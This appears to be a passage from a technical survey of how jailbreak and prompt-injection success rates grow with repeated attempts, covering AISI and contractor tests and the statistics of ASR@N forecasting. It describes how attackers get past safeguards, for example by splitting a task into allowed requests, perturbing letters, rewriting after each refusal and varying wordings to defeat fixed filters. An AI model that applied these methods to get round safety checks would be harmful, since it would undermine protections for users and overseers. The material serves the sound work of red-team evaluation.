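The computer-use test resembles the invented example at the start. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, or 0.07% of attempts and 14% of scenarios, which makes the whole-model bag positive. Five attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in the same test, all in one scenario, or 0.18% of attempts and 7% of scenarios. Fable 5.1 did better by attempts and Opus 5 by scenarios. Anthropic considers the difference in attempts too small to distinguish from noise, so neither ranking should be taken seriously, but a reader who saw only one measure would not know that the other reverses the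 ranking.

With the stronger coding attacker, the scenario count hardly separates the models. The attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking and 40% against Sonnet 5 without it, but it succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against both. A budget of 200 attempts is also generous to the attacker. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't practise on their target, and that each repeated attempt raises the risk of detection.

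The success rate can rise sharply between the first attempt in a budget and the last, according to figures VentureBeat reports from an earlier system card, for Claude Opus 4.6. In a prompt-injection test on a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

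It isn't always clear which model is in a whole-model bag. When one of Fable 5.1's safety classifiers blocks a request, an older model may answer instead. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and all the successful attacks came from its responses. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. The 56.87% figure therefore fairly describes the system a customer would use without the extra protections, rather than Fable 5.1 alone.

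The card gives less detail about bags for directly harmful requests. In one test, Anthropic put 61 malicious coding requests to Mythos 5.1 ten times each, without additional safeguards, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. That leaves about 59 of the 610 attempts not refused. These could come from as few as six requests or as many as 59, so ASR@10, the share of requests that succeed at least once in ten attempts, could be anywhere from about 10% to 97%. Published results that give only the share of successful attempts don't determine this rate.

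### Competitions and automated attacks

The 1,804 attacks in Gray Swan's test came from public competitions to write prompt injections that worked on leading models. In an open competition, the bag contains whatever the participants try, so knowing only that somebody succeeded is not very informative. The collected attacks are more useful because a tester can run the same set on other models.

How the organisers choose that set affects the result. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked on many models. The models targeted in its competitions tend to do worse on the resulting test because participants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that weren't targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but the bag then holds attacks that people wrote for other models, and a determined attacker would write new ones.

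The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used attacks from its own public competition to study whether more capable models are harder to attack. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures robustness by the average success rate of a selected set of attacks, not by an any-success rate. A model's score on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

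An automated attacker can fill much larger bags. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes AI4I's jailbreak tests of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which covered 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. These usually worked within the first one or two rewrites, and further rewrites added little. The number of attempts therefore doesn't fully describe a tester's budget, because two well-chosen attempts can achieve more than thousands of poor ones.

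### Budgets in hours of expert work

AISI lets its experts work until they have a universal jailbreak and records how long they needed, rather than fixing a number of attempts. It calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests. According to the UK government (2025), the institute's report covers two years of testing, during which AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. AISI also reports that the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

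AISI's verdict is the same for every system, so the time each jailbreak took is more informative. Experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second. Part of the difference is that the expert attacking the first system found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the testers of the second had to develop a new attack. The 10 minutes therefore leave out the time somebody else spent discovering the weakness.

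The time needed for a jailbreak also depends on the subject of the requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A whole-model verdict based only on biology would make the model look safer than it is, and one based on the easiest subject would hide its stronger protection against biological misuse.

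AISI has continued to find universal jailbreaks in newer models. The Decoder reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. According to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before that model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

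Fable 5.1 did better in a test by Trajectory Labs, a contractor for Anthropic. Its testers spent about 74 hours on cybersecurity tasks and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. This isn't directly comparable to AISI's six hours for GPT-5.5, because the testers and tasks were different. Trajectory Labs' tasks also required a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), whereas a universal jailbreak only has to get the model to comply.

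The testers reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, they had split the task into smaller defensive or educational requests, each of which Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. No single response from Fable 5.1 broke the policy, so the bag is negative under the standard assumption, however large it is. Taking the maximum over the responses therefore misses harm that arises only when someone combines several harmless answers.

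## How the chance of a success grows with the number of attempts

In the invented log of 20,000 attempts, a 0.05% chance of success per attempt gave a 4.9% chance per request. The formula behind that figure assumes that all requests are equally hard. When they aren't, the success rate over a list of requests can grow far more slowly with more attempts.

### One request

Let p be the per-attempt success probability on one request. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all N fail is that number multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The bag is positive unless this happens, so

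P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1%, Nguyen and colleagues calculate a chance of about 60% that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds. Each attempt has the same 1% chance of success, so every 69 additional attempts halve the chance that none has succeeded.

The attempts in a bag may also have different probabilities, for example because the tester uses several wordings. If these are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one success becomes

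1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In multiple instance learning, this formula is called noisy-OR. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) compares it with max pooling. Noisy-OR treats the instance scores as probabilities and calculates the probability that the bag is positive under the standard assumption. For three instances that each score 30%, max pooling gives 30% and noisy-OR gives 66%. If every score is 0 or 1, both give the same result.

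*Relaxed Multiple-Instance SVM with Application to Object Discovery* (2015) points out that one instance that is certain to be positive makes the whole bag certain to be positive. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of at least one success. If one attempt is sure to work and the other nine are sure to fail, the average is the same, but the bag is always positive. For a given average, equal probabilities within a bag are the worst case for the attacker. Differences in probability between requests, however, lower the average chance of at least one success.

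### A list of unequal requests

Suppose two lists of requests both have a one-shot rate of 10%. On the first, every request has a success probability p of 10%. On the second, p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, which is defined on numbers between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1), where α and β are parameters, and its average is α / (α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the average is 10%, but p is below 0.1% for about half the requests and above 50% for about 8% of them.

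| Attempts per request | Every request at 10% | Beta(0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 41% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 53% |

To succeed on 95% of requests, an attacker needs 29 attempts per request on the first list and about five trillion on the second.

On the second list, the easy requests succeed almost at once, and further successes on them don't change the result. Among requests that have failed j times, the next attempt succeeds with probability α / (α + β + j), which is 10% at the start, 0.9% after ten failures and 0.1% after 100. The probability falls because the requests that remain are mostly hard, although the difficulty of each request stays the same.

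The average rate therefore can't predict ASR@N. The correct method applies the formula to each request and then averages the results. Nguyen and colleagues warn that applying it to the average probability generally gives a different answer. The answer from the average probability is never too low, because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p, so the average failure chance is at least as high as that at the average p. In the most extreme case, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, and the success rate stays at 10% however many attempts the tester makes.

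The error can be large with real data too. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, the small Qwen model gave unsafe responses in 6.2% of attempts without a safety prompt. Putting 6.2% into the formula gives an ASR@25 of 80%, but the measured figure was 18.2%.

The average success rate is enough to calculate the chance of at least one success if the attacker would be happy with any harmful answer and picks a new request at random for each attempt. Feng and colleagues show that every attempt then has an overall chance of success equal to the average. On either list, ten such attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success.

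### Why the total follows a power law

Hughes and colleagues, who tested repeated jailbreak attempts on several models in 2024, found that success rates over a list of requests roughly follow the curve

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a N^(−b)

where a and b are constants that differ between models. When the success rate is close to 1, its negative logarithm is almost equal to the failure rate, 1 − ASR@N. The curve therefore means that the share of unbroken requests falls as a power of N, at least once most requests have succeeded.

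This is odd, because on a single request the chance of failure falls exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined the same jailbreak data, which covered 159 requests from the published list HarmBench. The chance of failure fell exponentially on each request, as the formula requires, but the average over all the requests followed a power law for most models.

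On a single request, a fixed number of extra attempts halves the chance of failure. Under a power law, halving it requires multiplying the total number of attempts by a fixed factor. With the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues list, that factor is about 4 for GPT-4o mini (b = 0.492) and about 15 for Gemini 1.5 Pro (b = 0.256).

Their explanation is that some requests have success probabilities very close to zero. After N attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded, so the failures come mostly from requests with p around 1/N or below. How fast the total falls depends on how many such requests there are. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across requests. The theorem says that if, for p close to zero,

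f(p) ≈ C p^(b−1)

with positive constants C and b, then for large N

−log(ASR@N) ≈ C Γ(b) N^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. If the density behaves like a power of p near zero, the aggregate failure rate behaves like a power of N. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a true power law in N requires this kind of density near zero.

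The first direction takes only a few steps. The average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^N f(p) over all values of p. For large N, only small values of p contribute much, and for those (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). The integral is then approximately

∫ e^(−Np) C p^(b−1) dp = C Γ(b) N^(−b)

The theorem is easiest to check on a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The density is 1 everywhere in that range, so b and C are both 1, and the theorem gives a failure rate of about 1/N. The exact rate is 1/(N + 1).

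If no request has a near-zero chance of success per attempt, the average chance that all attempts fail does not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain why that average fell faster than any power law for Llama 3 8B, the model on which every request succeeded within the sampling budget. On any finite list, the hardest request eventually dominates the average, and the chance that all attempts at that request fail drops exponentially. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes on similar grounds that the measured curves are clean power laws.

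Sampling stopped at the first success and ran in batches of 60, so the attempts were not strictly independent. Schaeffer and colleagues expect this to affect the estimated exponents but not the theorem.

They suggest that such distributions are common because people who compile benchmarks deliberately include a range of difficulty, and because researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat curve. If that is right, the exponent depends on the choice of requests as much as on the model, and a tester could make the same model look much easier to break by removing the hardest requests.

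### Forecasting from a small test

A tester who has made n attempts on a request can estimate its chance of success for any smaller number N without a theory of difficulty. If c of the n attempts succeeded, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

where C(a, b) now stands for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of N attempts that contain no success. With one success in 100 attempts, half of all groups of 50 contain it, so the estimate for N = 50 is 50%. Setting p to 1% and using 1 − (1 − p)^N would give only 39%. The simpler method is too low on average, because its errors in p don't cancel out.

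The counting method only works up to N = n. To forecast further, a tester could plot the measured curve on logarithmic scales, where a power law is a straight line, and extend the line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why this works badly in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points on the curve aren't independent, because they come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others, but ordinary line fitting assumes independent, equally noisy points. The curve may also not yet follow a power law at the values of N the tester can measure. On data that included jailbreak attempts, the extended lines often reached success rates above 100%.

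Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the success counts and calculate the curve from that. This method came closest to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem across the models and data sets they tried. SABER, which Feng and colleagues propose for jailbreaks, uses the same fit.

1. The tester makes n attempts on each request and counts the successes, k.

2. The tester fits α and β. If success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, the chance of seeing k successes in n attempts is

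   C(n, k) B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

   where B(x, y) = Γ(x) Γ(y) / Γ(x + y). Statisticians call this the beta-binomial distribution. A computer multiplies these chances over all the requests and searches for the α and β that make the product as large as possible.

3. The fitted values give the forecast

   ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α)

This is the same power law with α in place of b, because a Beta density is roughly proportional to p^(α−1) near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues had already derived this result in an appendix.

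4. In the "anchored" version, which usually performed best, the tester replaces the constant in square brackets with a measurement:

   ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) (n / N)^α

Suppose that 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and that α is 0.3. To forecast the share that will still not have succeeded after 1,000 attempts, multiply the remaining 40% by (100 / 1,000)^0.3, or about 0.5. This gives about 20%, so the forecast for ASR@1000 is about 80%. The anchored version doesn't need β, and it starts from the measured success rate even if the Beta distribution fits imperfectly.

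The beta-binomial fit also avoids assuming that a request with no observed successes can never succeed. If p is 0.2%, there is an 82% chance that the first 100 attempts all fail. A tester who then sets p to zero will forecast no success at any N, but the real chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86%. The fit uses the results for the rest of the list to estimate how many requests are likely to have a low but nonzero p.

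### How good the forecasts are

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the 159 HarmBench requests in all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request in each combination, drew 100 of these as the small test, used them to forecast ASR@1000, and compared the forecast with the rate in the full data. The baseline estimated p separately for each request and put the estimate into 1 − (1 − p)^N.

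The paper's abstract gives SABER's average error as 1.66 percentage points, but the introduction gives 1.25. Both give 12.04 for the baseline. The 12 errors in the results table average 1.66, so 1.66 is the better figure. A separate comparison in the paper, for the same numbers of attempts, gives 1.8 for SABER and 9.4 for the baseline, a smaller but still large improvement.

These averages make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. In six of the 12 combinations, the true ASR@1000 was above 97%, which leaves little room for a forecast to be too high. The largest error was 6 points, for the text augmentation attack on GPT-4.1-mini, where SABER forecast 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues note that the forecasts are more often too low than too high, which is the more dangerous error for a developer.

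They also tested whether the Beta distribution fits the data. It passed in nine combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. The forecasts for the two failures were off by only 0.5 and 2.3 points, so a poor fit doesn't always make the forecast inaccurate, but the marginal case had the 6-point error. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method to other data and found that a single Beta distribution did not fit, because many requests never succeeded in 100 draws.

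Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests can never succeed, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%. A request with p = 0 and one with p = 0.001% look the same after 100 attempts, so a small test gives little evidence of where the curve will level off. Forecasting is even harder when a test has produced no successes.

The evidence supports forecasting to about ten times the number of attempts tested, on models that the attacks break fairly often. Both target models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, are old and small, and Feng and colleagues left out frontier models because of the cost. The evidence does not establish the same accuracy for a current model on which nearly every attempt fails.

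Kazdan and colleagues simulated different ways of dividing 10,000 attempts among requests, and their estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Adding requests helped more than adding attempts per request, because α describes how requests differ from one another. When the list of requests is fixed, they recommend giving the next attempt to whichever request has had the fewest successes so far, since the hardest requests determine the curve at large N.

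### Rankings that change with the budget

If two attacks have different values of α, the one that is better at first may not stay better. Feng and colleagues found that on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM beat text augmentation with one attempt per request, but text augmentation was ahead at N = 15. The table shows their fitted parameters and measured rates for four of the combinations, all with the same judge. The one-shot rates are α / (α + β).

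| Attack | Target | α | β | One-shot rate from the fit | Measured ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 75.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | almost 100% |
| Text augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 92.6% |
| Text augmentation | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5% | 97.6% |

ADV-LLM is the best of the three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with one attempt and the worst with 1,000. Its low α means it works very well on some requests and hardly ever on many others. Text augmentation has a lower average success rate but leaves fewer requests with almost no chance of success, so it keeps improving with more attempts. The attack in the last row succeeds about one time in 20 but eventually breaks nearly every request.

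Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, because N^(−α) then falls slowly. The table is consistent with the formula, but they write at one point that risk grows rapidly when α is small.

The SABER paper also suggests reporting the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. With text augmentation on Llama 3.1 8B, 95% of requests had succeeded after 484 attempts each, and SABER's forecast from 200 attempts was 466. With Jailbreak-R1 on the same model, the actual number was 320 and the forecast was 382. The number of attempts is easier to relate to an attacker's effort than a success rate at an arbitrary N, but small errors in α can change the forecast a great deal.

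Nguyen and colleagues report another reversal, on the small model Vicuna. With one response per request, an attack called DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests, while a rewriting attack with up to 25 responses succeeded on 64%. When both had at most five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack may have fallen partly because it had one starting point instead of five. DeepInception's rise is easier to interpret because the only change was that it got five responses to each prompt instead of one. If all 50 requests had been equally hard, its success rate should have reached about 85%.

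## Attempts that are not independent

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N holds when the attempts on a request are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Attempts in real bags often depend on each other. They may share a wording or use small variations of one idea. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises each wording based on earlier failures.

Attempts in the same bag can be closely related. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) describes a test with 727 attempts per request, all generated by only six attack algorithms. GCG supplies 250 of them, because the testers tried the intermediate wordings from its search as well as the final one. Neighbouring wordings tend to be very similar, so if one fails, the next will probably fail too. Putting N = 727 into the formula would treat all the attempts as independent.

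In the extreme case, the attempts are copies. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports making this mistake in its own experiments. The researchers sent one fixed wording 100 times to a model that used greedy decoding and a fixed seed, so the responses differed only through small hardware effects. The problem was hard to spot because each stored response was genuine, but the 100 attempts were effectively one attempt. The researchers turned on random sampling and repeated all the experiments. They recommend dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts, which gave 0.97 to 1.00 in the main experiments after the fix.

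A low figure on this check can come from a filter that works, since it will return the same stock refusal every time. Attempts with a high figure may still not be independent, because a model can refuse one wording in 100 different ways, and all of those attempts share whatever made the wording fail.

### Shared luck

If a tester picks a wording at random and collects M completions of it, all M fail with probability (1 − p)^M, where p is the wording's success probability. Because this function is convex in p, differences in p between wordings raise the average chance that all M completions fail, just as differences between requests did in the previous section. For example, if half of all wordings never work and half work 20% of the time, ten completions of a randomly chosen wording all fail 55% of the time. If every wording worked 10% of the time, all ten would fail 35% of the time.

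When some wordings work better than others, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds falls if many attempts reuse a single randomly drawn wording, but not if each attempt draws a new one.

The effect can be very large. Suppose one wording in ten succeeds half the time and the rest never do, so that the average success rate is 5%. A tester with 100 attempts can divide them in several ways:

| Wordings | Completions of each | Chance of at least one success | Effective number of independent attempts |
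|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 65% | 20.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 100 |

If all 100 completions use a single wording, the chance of at least one success is about 10%, because success is almost certain if the wording is among the 10% that can work and impossible otherwise. With ten wordings and ten completions of each, a given wording fails every time with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.9001. All ten fail with probability 0.9001¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. With 100 wordings used once each, the attempts are independent and all fail with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.4%.

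The last column gives the number n of independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, that would give the same chance P as in the third column, so 1 − 0.95ⁿ = P. A hundred completions of one wording are equivalent to about two independent attempts because each failure is evidence that the wording is unlikely to work. The first completion has a 5% chance of success. After one failure, the next has a 2.6% chance, and after five failures, the next has a 0.17% chance.

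### Measuring the dependence

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, a study of how to train models to give more varied answers, use a quicker approximation:

effective number ≈ k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of attempts and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts. The k attempts count in full if ρ is 0 and as a single attempt if ρ is 1. The formula resembles a correction from survey research, where ten people from one household usually provide less information than ten strangers do. In the example above, ρ is 0.47 for two attempts that share a wording. The formula gives 2.1 for the single wording and, with the correlation averaged over all pairs of attempts, 19 for the ten wordings. Both are close to the exact values, although Shah and colleagues call the formula crude.

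A tester can estimate ρ by taking wordings that have worked once and sending them again. If such a wording succeeds again with probability r, and the average success rate is p, then

ρ = (r − p) / (1 − p)

For hard requests, p is close to zero, so ρ is close to r. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) collected data suitable for estimating r in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack randomly changes the letters of a request until one version works. They then sent each successful version another 100 times and got harmful answers between 15% and 46% of the time, depending on the model. With correlations in that range, 100 completions of one wording are equivalent, under the approximation, to between two and six independent attempts.

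*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running every attack several times to find out how reliable it is, but points out that within a fixed budget, each repetition of a wording leaves one fewer attempt for testing something new.

Hughes and colleagues also compared 500 altered versions of each request with 500 completions of the unaltered request. On three models from different developers, the altered versions succeeded for 24% to 68% of requests, 3.5 to 22 times the rate for plain repetition. Some of this gain may be unrelated to dependence between attempts, because the changes may also have made the average attempt more likely to succeed.

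The dependence is strongest when a fixed filter screens the prompt. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, a wording it blocks once will fail every time. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, an attack on Llama 3.1 8B behind such a filter succeeded on 13 of 100 requests when it used one fixed wording per request and on 57 when it varied the wording.

A second comparison, on Gemma 2 9B, shows how misleading the average can be. A filter stopped 95.6% of attempts, while SAGE, a defence in which the model checks each prompt itself, stopped 99.8%. Yet when each request was attempted 100 times, at least one attempt succeeded on 10 requests with the filter and on 12 with SAGE. These rates correspond to about 440 successes with the filter and 20 with SAGE, or 44 and fewer than two per broken request. With SAGE, the model makes a new, partly random decision on every attempt, so the rare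 failures are spread more widely.

Results can also be correlated between bags. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each took to break and found correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between the rankings for most pairs of models. A tester who runs the same requests on a second model therefore learns less about which requests are hard than they would if the bags were independent.

### Searches that learn from failure

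An attacker who learns from failures can do better than independence allows. For attempts of any kind, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_N)

where hⱼ is the chance that attempt j succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed. Independent attempts with equal chances have the same h throughout. When attempts share a wording, h falls. When the attacker replaces whatever has just failed, h can rise.

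Suppose one of ten keys on a keychain opens the door. Someone who picks a key at random each time, without setting aside the ones that failed, has a 65% chance of getting in within ten tries, while someone who sets the failed keys aside is certain to get in. Before the first try, each of the ten tries has a 10% chance of using the right key in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the dependence between tries. No finite number of independent tries makes success certain, so the effective number is infinite.

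Real attackers rarely have such a complete list, but they can learn from failed attempts. Hughes and colleagues had GPT-4o write a prefix for the requests and improve it over as many as 30 rounds, using the results of earlier versions. Adding such a prefix to the random changes raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 86% to 97%.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that 1 − (1 − p)^N may not describe adaptive attacks. It can be too low or too high, because revisions may improve on earlier attempts but may also share a bad starting idea. Their version of PAIR, an attack in which a second model revises the wording, makes up to nine attempts per request in three chains of up to three revisions, so a weak starting point can spoil a whole chain. In AI4I's tests, most of the benefit came from the first one or two rewrites, so h apparently rose after the first refusal and then fell.

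Competition results offer a rough test of the simple formula. If every team had the same constant chance of success per attempt, the number of failures before the first success would follow a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is about equal to its mean. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports both figures for a prompt-injection contest with adaptive teams. Against a text classifier, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, with a standard deviation of 426. Against a language model acting as judge, the mean was 506 and the standard deviation was 948.

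The simple formula clearly doesn't fit, but we can't tell why from these figures. Some teams may have been more skilled, some levels were harder, and teams may have learned during the contest. At the fourth level alone, the classifier's figures were much closer to the geometric pattern, with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 74. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed.

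### Separate budgets for wordings and completions

In *Escaping Alignment*, from September 2026, Marco Biroli replaces the single number of attempts with two. The attacker tries N wordings of each request and collects M completions of each wording. If p is the success probability of one particular wording, then

ASR@(N, M) = average over requests of { 1 − [average over wordings of (1 − p)^M]^N }

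The inner average is the chance that a randomly chosen wording fails on all M completions. Raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N wordings fail, if the attacker draws them independently. In the invented example, the inner average is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5^M, which gives all three rows of the table.

With M = 1, only the average success rate of each request matters, and the formula becomes the familiar one that Feng and colleagues use in SABER. Biroli also uses convexity to show that M = 1 is always the attacker's best choice if a completion from a new wording takes no more computing than another from the same wording. If processing a new prompt adds as much computing as generating one completion, he estimates that the best choice for one small model is about four completions per wording.

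To predict the whole surface from a few numbers, Biroli borrows a picture from physics in which the model has to cross a barrier to get from safe to unsafe text. At the standard temperature, the success probability of a wording is

p = e^(−α − η)

with a cap at 1. The first part of the barrier, α, belongs to the request. The second, η, differs from wording to wording and follows an exponential distribution with rate β, which also belongs to the request. Across requests, α and log β follow a joint normal distribution. Five numbers therefore describe a model under a given attack: the averages of α and log β, their spreads, and the correlation between them.

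The main experiments used two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 400 requests from AdvBench. For each request, Biroli collected 300 completions for each of 100 wordings. A separate run used 10,000 wordings per request with one completion each. Smaller tests on three other models used 100 requests, 40 wordings and 20 or 32 completions. Biroli made most of these wordings by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so no one could type them. The noise was adjusted for each model so that attempts typically succeeded a few per cent of the time. Random changes to letters gave different values for the five numbers, but the same form of law fitted.

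The fitted values give a typical success rate for each model and show how much the rate varies between requests. For about two thirds of requests, the success rate differs from the typical rate by no more than the factor in the last column.

| Model | Typical success rate per attempt | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training to follow instructions | 49% | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 6.6 |
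| Gemma 2 9B | 4.8% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.6% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2% | 5.8 |

These results show that the models differ in both how strongly and how unevenly they resist. They are not a safety ranking, because the noise differed between models.

With the five numbers, the predicted success rates for up to 100 wordings and 100 completions were off by 3.6 percentage points on average. Fitting every request separately, which takes 800 numbers, reduced the error only to 3.4 points. Biroli also checked whether the differences in success rate come from the wording itself. A linear formula based on Qwen2.5 3B's internal state after reading a prompt, but before writing anything, explained 69% of the variation in log success rate between wordings of the same request. On Gemma, a similar formula explained only 19%, partly because each wording's success rate was measured from fewer completions.

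Biroli's values for a typical request on Qwen2.5 3B also provide a more realistic test of the effective-number approximation. They imply that 100 completions of one wording have a 66% chance of at least one success, while 100 wordings with one completion each have a 99% chance. The 100 completions of one wording are therefore equivalent to about 22 independent attempts, but the approximation gives only nine. The correlation ρ depends only on the average and variance of p, whereas the chance that every attempt fails depends on the whole distribution of p, especially after many attempts.

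### From 100 wordings to 10,000

Biroli fitted the five numbers to the tests with 100 wordings and used them to predict the share of requests that would remain unbroken after up to 10,000 wordings. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen models. Predictions from a Beta distribution of success probabilities, as in SABER, were off by a factor of 1.6 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger.

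Two details make this less impressive as a forecasting method. First, the fit used 100 × 300 = 30,000 completions per request to predict the result of 10,000, so it extrapolates to more wordings but saves no attempts. Second, the factors apply to the share of unbroken requests, which becomes very small. If 1% remain unbroken and the forecast is 1.6%, the error in the success rate is only 0.6 percentage points. SABER's good results at 1,000 attempts are therefore compatible with Biroli's. On Qwen2.5 3B, the two laws were equally accurate up to about 300 wordings.

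They disagree about what happens further out. Under a power law, the exponent b stays the same as N grows. Biroli measured the exponent at different values of N on Qwen2.5 7B, using the stricter of his two judges:

| Wordings per request | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured exponent | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Exponent from Biroli's law | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

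A power law fitted to the first 100 wordings gives at most 0.28. No single request accounted for most of the unbroken share in this range, so one unusually hard request can't explain the rise.

The drift follows from the distribution of difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a lasting power law requires a certain kind of density near zero, which a Beta distribution has. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of the average success rate is approximately normally distributed across requests, so there are fewer extremely hard requests than under any power law. For Qwen2.5 7B, with the more lenient judge, the fitted values imply that about 31 of 400 requests have an average success rate below 0.1%, about one below 0.01%, and practically none below 0.001%. Under a Beta law, each tenfold drop in the threshold would reduce the number by the same factor.

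A rising exponent at small N doesn't distinguish Biroli's law from a Beta law, because the exponent of a Beta law also rises before levelling off at α. It gets close to α once N is about ten times β. The β values from Feng and colleagues' fits in the previous section were all below 15, so for such attacks the exponent should be nearly flat after about 150 attempts under a Beta law, but would keep rising under Biroli's.

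To see which happens, a tester would need thousands of requests, so that more than one or two very hard ones remain, and at least 10,000 independently drawn wordings for each. The judge would also have to mark very few failed attempts as successes, since these errors can make hard requests look easy. Biroli's test on 200 HarmBench requests was inconclusive under the stricter labels, because at least 86 requests never succeeded in 1,950 attempts and all the laws predicted the results about equally well.

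Current evidence favours a drifting exponent for random noise on two small Qwen models. Biroli didn't test paraphrases, and the statistical model isn't meant for attacks that revise their wording after a failure.

### A crossover to exponential decline

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a third law. They describe a change from polynomial to exponential growth in the success rate, but a success rate can't grow exponentially for long, since it stops at 100%. What changes is how fast the share of failures falls. After k samples, that share is approximately

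C k^(−ν) e^(−μk)

If μ is zero, this is a power law. If μ is positive, the exponential factor eventually dominates.

Their theorem links μ to the safest requests. Without a strong attack, some requests may have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero, which gives μ = 0. A strong attack may raise the chance of success above some minimum for every request, and then the chance that all attempts fail drops exponentially even for the safest request. In their experiments, plain requests followed a power law. When text from the GCG or AutoDAN attacks was added, weaker models such as Llama 3.2 3B showed the exponential factor, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law.

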